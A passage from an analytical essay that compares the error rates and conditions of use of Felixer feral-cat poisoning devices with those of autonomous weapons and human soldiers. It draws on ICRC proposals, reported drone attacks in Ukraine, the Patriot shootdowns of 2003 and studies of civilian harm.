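Some difficulties remain even with these targets. Wood notes that some anti-tank weapons detect targets by particular sounds or ground vibrations, and might attack heavy construction or farm machinery. Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and make rapid assaults, so even perfect recognition of a vehicle may not show what it is being used for. The weapon or its users must also take account of any civilians near a lawful target. Sparrow thinks that restricting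 a weapon to one area does little to help it recognise enemies who have surrendered or are too badly damaged to fight. Surrender beacons might, however, be more practical on ships and tanks than on people.

Wood extends the argument to attacks on people. In a war between regular armies, the weapon would need to recognise enemy uniforms about as well as a soldier does, and Wood thinks machines can already do this. Where fighters wear no uniform, Wood suggests that a cautious weapon could treat each person as a civilian until that person took a direct part in the fighting, for example by aiming a gun at friendly troops. Soldiers in such wars often have to do the same.

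A weapon following that rule would spare many people whom it could lawfully attack. Lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by mobile phone and people who lay roadside bombs may all be taking a direct part in hostilities, but Wood accepts that this can be hard to detect. Missing them may be acceptable if it protects civilians. Interpreting what the weapon does detect is a harder problem. A shopkeeper shooting at looters and a fighter shooting at soldiers can make the same movements with the same rifle. To tell them apart, the weapon has to identify who is being shot at, which is easy if they are its own side's troops and carry transponders, but hard if the fighter is shooting at other civilians.

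Rosert and Sauer warn that if campaigners object only that autonomous weapons endanger civilians, governments may respond by limiting the weapons to kill boxes or the high seas, and the campaigners will have lost their case for a complete ban. Rosert and Sauer would not find this limit sufficient, because they also object to machines killing soldiers. However, the restriction seems a sound answer to the narrower question of whether a machine can recognise its target, as long as commanders keep to it.

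### Opponents who study the machine

Cats can be difficult to catch or target. Bettink and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that cage traps may never catch some wary cats. Read and colleagues chose sensors that needed no reflector on the far side of the path, partly because a reflector might frighten animals away, and they made the firing mechanism fast and silent. Wayne and colleagues hid their Felixers among vegetation and thought that careful camouflage would help the machines target more cats.

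A wary cat only avoids the Felixer. It doesn't work out that the software checks the gap under its belly, and so doesn't crouch to be misclassified as a wombat. Its wariness means the device misses more cats, but doesn't affect how often it fires at kangaroos.

Human opponents can affect both kinds of error. Devitt lists ways in which a fighter might pass for a civilian, including going without a uniform, hiding weapons, travelling with a child and feeding false information to intelligence networks. These tactics let more fighters through unless the weapon's users widen its target profile, and the weapon will then strike more civilians because the fighters look like them. A Felixer's makers also face a trade-off between missed cats and wrong shots, but cats do not deliberately make it worse.

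An enemy can also corrupt the information that a weapon relies on. Devitt imagines a soldier in a tank aiming at a military building while a data feed shows civilians walking in front of it. The enemy has faked the feed to protect the building, but civilians happen to be there. A soldier who holds fire has made the right decision by luck. Devitt applies a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, which says roughly that someone knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. The soldier fails this test because the feed would have shown civilians even if no one had been there.

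That decision would count as a success in an ordinary tally of errors. To detect the problem, a tester would have to clear the street and see whether the warning disappeared. Felixer researchers seldom need such a check, because no animal can feed a false image to the machine's camera.

False surrender is particularly difficult to handle. If a machine always stops firing when people raise their hands, enemies can use the gesture to get close to it, but a machine that ignores raised hands will kill people who are really surrendering. The law prohibits this deception, and Wood stresses that a white flag does not protect someone who keeps fighting. The machine therefore has to keep watching people after it recognises the gesture, and be able to reclassify anyone who picks up a gun.

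This limits how long a weapon's test results remain useful. Kangaroos will probably walk past a Felixer next year much as they did during the trials, so the measured error rates remain a fair guide as long as the machine and its surroundings stay the same. An enemy who has captured a weapon or watched a few attacks may behave differently the next day. Armies can have their own people try to fool a weapon before using it, but a good result covers only the tricks those people thought of.

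## Are errors kept low by the sensor or by the conditions of use?

A Felixer's sensors can rule out most of what goes past, including mice, trucks and adults walking upright, with little help from the conditions of use. For animals built roughly like a cat, the low error rates also depend on where people put the machine, how they prepare the ground and which setting they choose. Nobody has run carelessly placed Felixers beside carefully placed ones to measure the difference, so the evidence comes from occasions when a precaution failed, when people changed a setting, or when they took the machine somewhere new.

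### Preparing a site

In their preparations, Wayne and colleagues listed the animals likely to meet a Felixer in the jarrah forest and assessed each species' tolerance of 1080, body shape, movement and grooming habits. For eight native species, including the southern bush rat, a single cartridge contains more than the dose that kills half the animals. They still judged the risk to all eight as very low, mainly because of the animals' size and shape. Because these species have little tolerance of the poison, their safety depends on the sensors.

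The team set a minimum of 100 detections for the numbat trial at Perth Zoo. Even with no errors in 100 detections, the true error rate could still have been as high as 3 per cent by the rule of three, six times the regulator's limit. Showing that the rate was below the limit would take about 600 independent passes without an error. The team next ran Felixers in photo-only mode inside a fenced sanctuary, where they expected many woylies and tammar wallabies to walk past.

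For the live trials in *Felixer™ grooming trap trials for conservation in the jarrah forest*, Wayne, Maxwell and colleagues (2023) chose minor forest tracks that they could close to the public, and locked each machine to a tree or another fixed object. Human safety and security restricted the choice so much that the sites were not always the best ones for finding cats. The team also lists human interference as a constraint on where managers can use the machines. At each site they set the Felixer on flat, compacted ground, with a backdrop no more than four metres away. They used conservative mode in the first three live trials and standard mode only in the fourth.

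Read and colleagues also inspected every image, whether or not the machine was armed. In the jarrah forest, the researchers put two extra cameras near each Felixer because its own photographs were often too poor to identify an animal from. Even so, they could not identify the species in about 10 per cent of all detections.

Before the fourth live trial, the Felixers spent about ten weeks in photo-only mode, almost as long as they later spent armed. The researchers then moved two of them, one because so many woylies were passing it that wrong shots were likely. Over the whole project, Felixers in standard mode wrongly targeted 21 of 2,088 non-targets in photo-only mode (1.0 per cent) and seven of 1,645 when armed (0.43 per cent). Both modes used the same software, so it cannot explain the fall. Moving the one Felixer away from the woylies probably explains part of it. The photo-only rate may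 also be higher because it includes a short trial at a site the researchers chose for its tammar wallabies, the species they most expected the Felixer to target wrongly.

Placement can also change the share of wrong shots, because more cats pass some sites than others. In Sturt National Park, Pedler and colleagues recorded 10.5 shots at cats per 100 trap nights on tracks beside fences and 2.0 on tracks away from them. Kangaroos also follow the fences, so the share of wrong shots probably fell by less than those figures suggest.

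### When a precaution fails

In the 2017 trial, a rock that blocked one Felixer's low beam accounted for at least a quarter of the 42 wrong targets. Sloping ground caused the opposite error, and five cats passed without being targeted. Read and colleagues therefore stress that users should clear and level the whole area the sensors cover.

The ground may also have contributed to the shooting of the bilby in Sturt. Staff had dragged the track smooth, and if this left a ridge of sand, a bilby walking along it would have crossed the beams at the height of a taller, longer-legged animal. The staff had also relaxed a precaution by running the machine in standard mode. One incident is not enough to tell whether the ground or the mode mattered more.

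The evidence about the settings is stronger. The setting is part of the software, but a person chooses it. In Sturt, the false-positive rate for kangaroos was 0.41 per cent in conservative mode and 2.25 per cent in standard mode. If the setting made no difference and the passes were independent, the chance of at least five of the nine errors occurring in standard mode would be about one in 70.

Pedler and colleagues now see considerable scope for using standard mode or the camera model in deserts that have no native animals the size of a cat. That is reasonable, but most of the kangaroo passes counted in the low overall error rate happened in conservative mode. A manager who relaxes the setting because of that result should expect a higher error rate.

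Human mistakes also let cats escape. One cat survived a shot from a Felixer that staff had not loaded properly. Researchers tracked it by radio for another nine months, and it went near other Felixers but never passed in front of one. The machines were out of action for about 15 to 18 per cent of available nights, and every unit went back to the manufacturer at least once. Many faults, such as jammed triggers and flat batteries, stopped the machine from firing or weakened the shot, so they spared cats but did not harm native animals. A weapon that fails in this way may leave the people it defends exposed. Pedler and colleagues concluded that Felixers need frequent checks by trained staff and suit sites that can afford this.

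The best evidence that the sensor keeps errors low is the camera model's clean record in the same park. If that record holds elsewhere, a better sensor could make some of the other precautions less important. So far, though, Felixers with cameras still need careful preparation. Reardon-Smith watched a ranger level the rainforest floor for one of them.

### Why new surroundings cause errors

Reardon-Smith links the Felixer's shots at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs to its move from the desert to places such as Kangaroo Island and the rainforests of north Queensland, but gives no counts. The shots at koalas are surprising because the makers had included the low beam partly to exclude them. Uneven ground might explain these shots, but nobody has published the sensor logs.

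A classifier separates targets from the other things its designers considered or had examples of. The early Felixer used limits on height, length and speed to identify cats. These worked well where few other animals fell within them, but a bush turkey could also meet them.

The overall false-positive rate also depends on which species pass most often. At the error rates from the Tasmanian trials, a Felixer that met only spotted-tailed quolls would have a false-positive rate of 0.19 per cent. If one in ten of the passing animals were a Tasmanian devil instead, the same machine would have a rate of about 2.5 per cent.

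New surroundings can also change the readings from a familiar animal, such as a cat or a wallaby, because of mud on a lens, dim light under trees or a slope in front of the beams. Much of the rainforest ranger's work helped keep the readings close to those the software could handle.

Software trained on photographs may learn to use red sand as evidence of a cat if most of its cat pictures show red sand. Many classifiers also have to assign every image to one of the categories they were trained on, so they can give a high score as a cat to an animal unlike any in their training photographs.

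This is one reason to retrain the camera model for each new setting. Many users expect a product that works out of the box, and the extra work frustrates some of them. A national parks employee told Reardon-Smith that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm". Retraining also makes earlier test results less relevant, because the new version may make different mistakes.

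An army has less choice about where it fights. It may have thousands of pictures of enemy tanks and very few of the tractors, buses and improvised trucks in the region it has just entered. It can collect more, but the people best placed to photograph those vehicles may live behind enemy lines.

### The ICRC's limits compared with a Felixer's

Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature is only one of the limits that the ICRC proposes for autonomous weapons. Most of the limits have a counterpart in the way people use Felixers:

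| Proposed limit | Felixer | Moving weapon in a contested area |
|---|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | Targets a species, which never changes | Possible, for example if it attacks only tanks |
| Limited duration | Runs for months | Possible, with a timer or little fuel |
| Limited area | One spot, with a range of four metres | Possible while its navigation works |
| Limited number of strikes | Eight cartridges at most | Possible for one weapon, harder for a swarm |
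| No civilians present | Few people nearby, but many native animals | Hard to verify |
| Supervision and a way to stop it | People check photographs afterwards | Possible while the radio link works |

A Felixer would fail two of these tests. It runs far longer than a cautious commander would leave a weapon active, and nobody watches it closely enough to stop a shot. These failures are tolerable because a forest track usually changes slowly and most native animals can survive a dose. The people who check the photographs can move the machine or change its setting before it makes the same mistake many more times. Soldiers could learn from a weapon's mistakes in the same way, but only after those mistakes had killed people.

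*Operationalising human control*, an article on the military education website Grounded Curiosity, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control while a weapon is in use. The Felixer relies on earlier input instead, with mostly good results. This is only weak evidence against the article's argument, because the Felixer's conditions of use change slowly and most of its wrong shots matter little. The article adds that users must understand both the weapon and the place where they use it, and so must a ranger with a Felixer.

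A Felixer holds up to eight cartridges and waits two minutes between shots, which limits the harm a badly placed machine can do before someone reloads it. In the jarrah forest, an average adult of the species that the machines misidentified would have to swallow more than seven doses in a short time to die. Wayne and colleagues call this impossible under the safety rules, but "extremely unlikely" might be more accurate, since a full magazine holds eight.

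Weapons compare least favourably with wildlife devices on the absence of civilians. Closed tracks, warning signs and remote sites keep most people away from a Felixer, which is one reason the trials recorded so few people passing it. But rangers cannot warn wallabies away, so the device has to work among the animals it must spare, and it sometimes fails to spare them. The ICRC would not allow an autonomous weapon to operate among civilians in this way.

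The ICRC interprets existing law as also requiring something close to the ecologists' survey of species. In its view, activating a weapon without knowing what besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. Users must also understand how darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures affect the sensors. A ranger can find out most of this by leaving the device in photo-only mode for a few months.

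Engineers can limit a moving weapon's target profile, flight time and number of strikes before launch, even if it will be used in a contested area. Conditions that depend on controlling the ground are harder to meet there, because the weapon's users cannot close the roads or spend ten weeks checking what it would have attacked. Supervision depends on a radio link, and enemy jamming of such links is one of the main reasons armies want weapons that can work without them. The ICRC points out that hacking and deception also make these weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime.

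A short flight can make up for some of this. Suppose soldiers watch a road by drone, see only tanks, and launch a weapon that can search that stretch of road for two minutes. They surveyed a small area recently, and little is likely to change before the strike. If the weapon instead searches a whole district for several hours, their survey soon goes out of date.

### Fixed defences and closed zones

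The strongest argument for autonomous weapons comes from places where armed forces control the conditions of use. The ICRC reports that many systems now in use stay in one place, sometimes with barriers to keep civilians out, and that people supervise almost all of them in real time. An anti-missile gun with an operator who can stop it meets the ICRC's demand for supervision better than a Felixer does.

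Such a gun could also have an equivalent of photo-only mode. A crew could disable the firing mechanism, leave the sensors running for months, and record every airliner, helicopter or fishing boat that the system would have attacked. Because the gun protects a known place, the recorded traffic would be a fair sample of later traffic, at least until war changes it. A ship's crew would have to repeat the exercise in new waters, especially when moving from the open ocean to a busy strait.

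Some sea and air zones offer similar advantages. A state can warn ships and aircraft to stay out, although some may not hear the warning, and it can monitor an empty stretch of ocean more easily than a town. The target may also be easier to distinguish. According to the ICRC, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine, whereas civilians fleeing in utility trucks could easily trigger one that responds to similar trucks adapted for soldiers.

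States have regulated weapons at sea by their conditions of use since 1907, when a Hague convention restricted automatic contact mines. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and an unanchored one within an hour of its users losing control of it. The ICRC cites the convention as a precedent for rules on autonomous weapons. A comparable rule would require drones to disarm themselves when they leave their assigned area or lose their radio link. This would go further than the ICRC's proposal, which accepts a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism where supervision is not feasible. It would also defeat the purpose of drones that armies buy to keep attacking through jamming.

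## What is known about the errors of autonomous weapons and of soldiers?

No armed force is known to have published how often its autonomous weapons attack the wrong target in combat. No such rate exists for soldiers either, although investigators have described many of their mistakes in detail. It is therefore impossible to say whether autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

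New Scientist reported in June 2026 that, according to the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, ten quadcopters with no connection to an operator had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in a Ukrainian test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and notes that Ukraine has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy's statements are still the only evidence, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous attacks and requires a person to verify the target, so it would have a reason to stay silent even if the test took place.

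Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the swarm had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. Even if that is accurate, it gives no error rate, because nobody has described what the drones flew past without attacking. Because the drones were set to destroy anything in the area, the only safeguard for civilians was the operators' choice of area.

There is more physical evidence about an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Russian drone killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation. The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which sent radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. One computer was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts said its code showed what kinds of target the drone could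 recognise. This evidence comes from one side in the war, but the reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones.

The investigators believe that an operator gives such a drone a destination, such as a petrol station, and that the drone picks its final target there, such as a propane tank. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* that this drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached the tanks. The deaths therefore reveal little about its target discrimination. Its software may have recognised the tanks correctly, in which case a count of recognition errors would not include this attack, although it killed three people.

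Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that when drones fly through jamming without a communications link, nobody can verify what they detected or targeted, even afterwards. The Zaporizhzhia wreckage is a partial exception because some of the drones did not explode and stayed largely intact. But a drone's code shows only what it could have attacked. To find out what it wrongly identified as a target, investigators would also need the images from its last few seconds.

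Russia and Ukraine are still testing autonomous drones. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea. As of late August there were no reports of deaths in the Crimean tests, and neither country appears to have published error rates.

### Hit rates and recognition rates

Until recently, according to Meduza, armed forces in Ukraine used machine vision on a large scale only to guide drones in the last part of their flight, after an operator had chosen the target. Most of the available figures describe this kind of system. A photo caption in UNITED24 Media gives success rates of up to 95 per cent for interceptor drones with AI assistance. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of attack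 drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

Those rates measure how often drones hit what they were aimed at, not whether the target was the right one. If an operator mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and the drone hits it, the attack counts as a success. The equivalent figure for a Felixer would be how often the gel lands on the animal, whether or not the animal is a cat.

Other systems advise people earlier in the process by picking out possible targets in images or intelligence records. According to Small Wars Journal, AI may help to detect, identify or prioritise targets in US operations, but a person decides whether to attack. In February 2024, Bloomberg published one of the few comparisons of such software with human analysts. Analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, whereas the algorithms of Maven, the Pentagon's main image-recognition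 project, were right about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow.

Those figures are nearly three years old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. They also seem to measure only the share of tanks each side recognised, which would mean miss rates of 16 and 40 per cent. They don't seem to cover how often either mistook a tractor for a tank, which matters more for civilians.

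A change of surroundings can also cause a military system to make errors that nobody notices. Defense One reported in December 2021 that a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, had described an experimental program for recognising missiles. Its developers had trained it on images taken at a slant. It was right about 25 per cent of the time on images taken from almost directly overhead, but its own accuracy estimate was 90 per cent. COTSbot could refer doubtful identifications of starfish to a person, but this safeguard fails if the machine does not classify a mistaken identification as doubtful. Sparrow similarly argues that a machine too unreliable to make ethical judgements is also too unreliable to identify which ones it should refer to a human.

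Lavender, an Israeli system that marked Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, has the best-known error rate of any advisory system that identifies people. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that the army had checked several hundred of the people Lavender marked and found it about 90 per cent accurate, which implies a false discovery rate of about 10 per cent. They said it had marked up to 37,000 people, so up to about 3,700 would have been mistakes if the sample was representative. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

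Lavender recommended targets but did not fire on them. Officers approved its recommendations, and some said they spent only about 20 seconds on each. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that this kind of human control is an illusion because operators are under pressure to defer to the AI. His claim seems too broad, since a person with enough time and separate information can catch a machine's mistakes. But a glance at the machine's own output adds little protection, and the results of such a system are not evidence of what careful human review would achieve.

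In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Anthropic's models, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. Amodei gave no error rate, and his statement was about the models of that time. It does not apply directly to the small recognition programs in drones, which are a different kind of software.

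### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Inquiries into older automated defences have been more informative. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on the night of 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people on board.

The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. It identified such missiles by flight path and speed, and the Tornado matched the profile as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The board thought the profile was too broad, because it covered missiles from all over the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. The aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed, so it did not respond to the Patriot's query. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which cut it off from information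 that might have identified the plane.

A crew member still had to approve the launch. But the crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft changed course.

In the later shootdown, the system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that a commander ordered the launchers made ready, and the Patriot, which was in automatic mode, fired. The system misidentified the aircraft in both cases, whether a person had to approve the shot or only failed to prevent it.

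In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. The designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the system engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control.

Its figures are a real example of the effect of a low base rate. If each sortie counts as one encounter, the Patriots did not engage more than 99.99 per cent of the friendly aircraft they encountered. Yet two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were with friendly aircraft. The calculation is crude, since some sorties never came near a Patriot and others passed several. But it suggests that even a very low false-positive rate was too high when so many of the aircraft were friendly.

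### How soldiers choose the wrong target

The largest study of human mistakes is by Larry Lewis and colleagues at CNA, an American research organisation that works mainly for the US military. They analysed more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* says that the incidents spanned 20 years and that each involved at least one of 12 pathways to harm. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) used this research to look for ways AI could protect civilians.

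In some of the incidents, commanders had knowingly accepted harm to civilians for a military advantage. But *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021), which Lewis co-wrote, attributes the vast majority to human error. The attackers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for fighters. They often misidentified people by connecting intelligence to the wrong person or place, or by reading hostile intent into innocent behaviour. In an example from *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a pilot attacked civilians and friendly troops after wrongly linking information about a threat to their location.

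These findings do not give an error rate for soldiers, because the researchers started with incidents in which civilians came to harm. The sample leaves out attacks that hit the right target and times when soldiers correctly held their fire. The large share of human errors also does not show that machines would do better. People chose almost all the targets in those wars, so almost any mistaken choice had to be human.

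On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul mistakenly killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Operators had followed the white Toyota Corolla he was driving for about eight hours because intelligence had warned of an attack using a car of that kind. The US Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake (Marguiles, 2025, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*). A better camera might have shown the children, but a machine set to look for a white Corolla would have found the same car and recognized it correctly.

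In PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, Lewis called the Kabul strike negligent and said he had seen the same patterns repeatedly in thousands of strikes. Senior US commanders denied there were systemic issues and pointed to their efforts to prevent civilian casualties. Both views may be partly right, since Devitt and colleagues say that the US-led coalitions reviewed the legality of every strike and still harmed significant numbers of civilians.

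Human error can lead to attacks even on marked sites that are on a list of protected places. In 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, and the organisation had reported its location. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces there, said that the crew entered the coordinates of the intended building while off their planned course, and the targeting system pointed to an empty field. They then chose the hospital because it matched a description of the target. When the aircraft returned to its original course, the system pointed to the right building, but the crew relied on the description.

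A machine that followed the coordinates might have avoided that mistake, but it might also have attacked the empty field. It would have been no better at recognising some protective emblems. Devitt and colleagues point out that a red cross or crescent may not show up on the infrared sensors many pilots use.

The Kunduz crew distrusted correct information from their equipment, unlike the Patriot crew, who trusted a machine's error. The crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, also misread correct information in July 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. US Navy investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. The investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

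### The "better than soldiers" argument

Ronald Arkin's case for autonomous weapons starts from human failings like these. He argues that future machines could take more risk to identify a target, have better sensors, combine information faster, and avoid the fear, anger and cognitive biases that distort soldiers' judgement. As Sparrow summarises the argument, a machine only has to distinguish lawful targets from protected people better than soldiers typically do.

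Arkin supports this with evidence of how US soldiers behaved in Iraq. In a 2006 US military survey, about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. A machine would not do this out of anger. But most of the incidents in the CNA study were honest mistakes, so Arkin's case for fewer civilian deaths depends more on better perception than on better self-control. A machine that relied on the same faulty intelligence could make many of the same mistakes, and a software fault could cause the same mistake across a whole fleet.

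Sparrow accepts that soldiers often behave badly in war, but thinks that human performance may be the wrong standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters is not excused because other soldiers typically kill three. Sparrow suggests that the right standard for protecting civilians from such killings is perfection, because each soldier could meet it, even though people seldom do.

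On this view, deploying a machine that its users expect to break the rules is defensible only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters. That is a consequentialist position, which judges actions solely by their results. Many people reject consequentialism, particularly in war, where they think some acts are wrong even if they save lives overall.

The objection is strong against a commander who knows that a weapon cannot recognise civilians and uses it among them anyway. It is weaker when the machine's mistakes are rare and its users have taken every reasonable precaution. Commanders who send out soldiers also know that some will make honest mistakes, and few people think this makes every such order wrong. Someone who shares Sparrow's view could reply that each soldier is at least able to follow the rules, while a machine that cannot make the necessary judgement is not. The disagreement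 is then about whether a machine's predictable error is more like a soldier's honest mistake or more like negligence by whoever sent the machine.

People who are not consequentialists can also prefer the more accurate weapon. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons, so as to minimise harm to civilians. Someone who regards this as a duty to each civilian could favour a machine that spares more of them and still think that other duties limit its use.

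Some advocates appeal to the wishes of the civilians at risk. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to ground operations by the Pakistani army, because the army was more destructive. Civilians might likewise prefer autonomous weapons to frightened or badly trained soldiers. Sparrow replies that such a preference is not meaningful consent, because the attackers have made both dangers unavoidable. The preference may be sensible, but it carries weight because of the lower risk of death, so the argument still depends on autonomous weapons being safer than soldiers.

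### Why nobody can make the comparison yet

To find out whether machines are safer, researchers would need records of the occasions when each held its fire as well as the occasions when it attacked. The Felixer's photographs provide such records, but the public evidence about weapons and soldiers is much thinner:

| What researchers need | Felixers | Autonomous weapons | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
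| What they attacked | A photograph of each shot | A few reports and some wreckage | Investigations of some attacks |
| What they spared | A photograph of each trigger | No published counts | No published counts |
| What it really was | People check the photographs | Sometimes checked after an attack | Sometimes checked after an attack |
| Targets they missed | Extra cameras in some trials | No published counts | No published counts |

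Even with a photograph of every encounter, researchers might not know whether a man with a rifle was a fighter. Investigators may look into his identity if he dies, but they rarely have a reason to if the soldiers let him go. Without knowing who he was, nobody can tell whether the soldiers were right to spare him or missed a target.

A fair test would also give soldiers and machines the same encounters, sensor images and time to decide. Otherwise, if an army sent machines after warships and soldiers into towns, the machines would look safer even if they were worse at the same task. The test should include many hard cases, and testers should record the software version, settings, weather and place with the results.

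A trial comparing soldiers with machines would also have to be large. Suppose that soldiers wrongly decide to attack 1 per cent of the civilians they encounter and a machine 0.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with a standard statistical test, researchers would need about 4,700 independent encounters with civilians for each. They could collect these safely with an equivalent of photo-only mode. But people in a peacetime trial do not behave like people under fire, and soldiers who know that nobody will die may make different decisions.

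Armed forces have several reasons to keep such data secret. An enemy who learned that a weapon missed most tanks in snow, or never attacked certain vehicles, could exploit this. Devitt and colleagues observe that armed forces benefit from hiding their operations and intentions while trying to understand the enemy's. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the companies building these systems fiercely protect their commercial secrets. Secrecy also shields both armed forces and companies from embarrassment. According to Small Wars Journal, a lack of operator logs and video would make alleged violations easier to deny.

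In some cases the data may not exist. A drone that cuts its radio link sends back no video, and if it explodes, it destroys any recording on board. Another drone could film the strike, or the weapon could transmit a few images just before impact, but jamming may block the signal, and an army under attack may not want to spend money on either method.

Military secrecy is a better reason for withholding images and technical details than for withholding every error rate. Armed forces could let independent inspectors examine the full records and publish only a few totals, such as how many civilians a weapon encountered in tests and how many it would have attacked. Even these totals might help an enemy, but much less than the images would. Some armed forces already share sensitive data with outsiders they trust. In January 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine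 would let its allies train AI models on its combat data.

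## How many mistakes are tolerable, and who answers for them?

No single error rate is tolerable for every device. One common approach is to weigh the harm from a wrong strike against the good from a right one, but many philosophers deny that anyone may weigh a civilian's life this way. If a Felixer makes a mistake, investigators can usually trace the person who set it up through permits and records. They have fewer records to work with after a mistake by an autonomous weapon, and they may find that nobody broke the law.

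### Who set the 5 per cent limit?

For their desert trial, Moseby and colleagues set their own limit on mistakes, 5 per cent of non-target passes, to give assurance that the devices would be safe on the edges of towns and among threatened species. One of the three, Read, invented the device. Setting the limit in advance was good practice, but the people who set it had reasons to want the device to meet it.

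The 5 per cent limit was also loose for that purpose. Non-target animals passed the Felixers 1,024 times, so the devices could have fired wrongly 51 times and still met the limit, although they fired at only 33 cats. Pet owners on the edge of a town would bear much of the risk, and might well have asked for a stricter limit. The pesticide regulator's limit is 0.5 per cent, a tenth of that.

Animals cannot negotiate a limit on mistakes, so a public body has to set one for them. Civilians could say what risk they would accept, but those most at risk usually live on the enemy's side. The army that benefits from the weapon chooses its firing threshold, and the law sets no maximum error rate for that army to meet.

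### When should a device fire?

Suppose that a correct strike is worth B, a wrong one costs C, and holding fire changes nothing. If p is the probability that the object is a true target, the expected value of firing is pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive only if:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The more a wrong strike costs, the surer the device has to be:

| Cost of a wrong strike | Fire only if p is above | Chance of error at that threshold |
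|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.8 | 1 in 5 |
| 99B | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| 999B | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |

The probability p must reflect the base rate as well as what the sensor detects. If one in every 1,000 passing animals is a cat, only 27 per cent of shots by a Felixer with the Sturt error rates would be at cats, so it should not fire even if the harm from a wrong shot is only 4B.

The device's confidence score may also be a poor estimate of p. The US Air Force's missile recogniser, for example, estimated 90 per cent when the true figure was about 25 per cent. At a threshold of 0.8, a weapon with that fault would fire, and each shot would lose 2.75B on average.

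People can also use the rule to judge a past record. In Sturt National Park, the Felixers fired at 293 cats and foxes and made 11 wrong shots. The shooting was worthwhile overall if a wrong shot did less than about 27 times as much harm as a right shot did good. In the standard-mode trial in the jarrah forest, which had 19 right shots and seven wrong ones, the limit was only 2.7 times. That trial may still have been worthwhile, because the researchers did not expect any of the seven animals to die.

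### The price of caution

A higher threshold means more missed targets. Pedler and colleagues' comparison of settings in Sturt gives a rough estimate of this trade-off. Out of 1,000 cats and 1,000 kangaroos passing a beam-operated Felixer, standard mode would fire at about 200 more cats and about 18 more kangaroos than conservative mode, or about 11 extra cats for each extra kangaroo. Standard mode is the better choice if the harm from a shot at a kangaroo is less than 11 times the benefit of a shot at a cat. This is probably true of red kangaroos, which tolerate the poison well, but it might not be true of a rare animal that tolerates it poorly.

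Caution reduces a device's effectiveness less when the target comes back. If a Felixer has a 20 per cent chance of firing each time a cat passes, it has an 89 per cent chance of firing at least once in ten passes. The chance is probably lower for small or wary cats, which the device may keep missing. But in the trial by Moseby and colleagues, Felixers later fired at at least three of the ten cats they had missed.

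An enemy soldier who survives may shoot first. If a missed target causes harm M, holding fire no longer changes nothing, and the rule becomes:

p > C ÷ (B + M + C)

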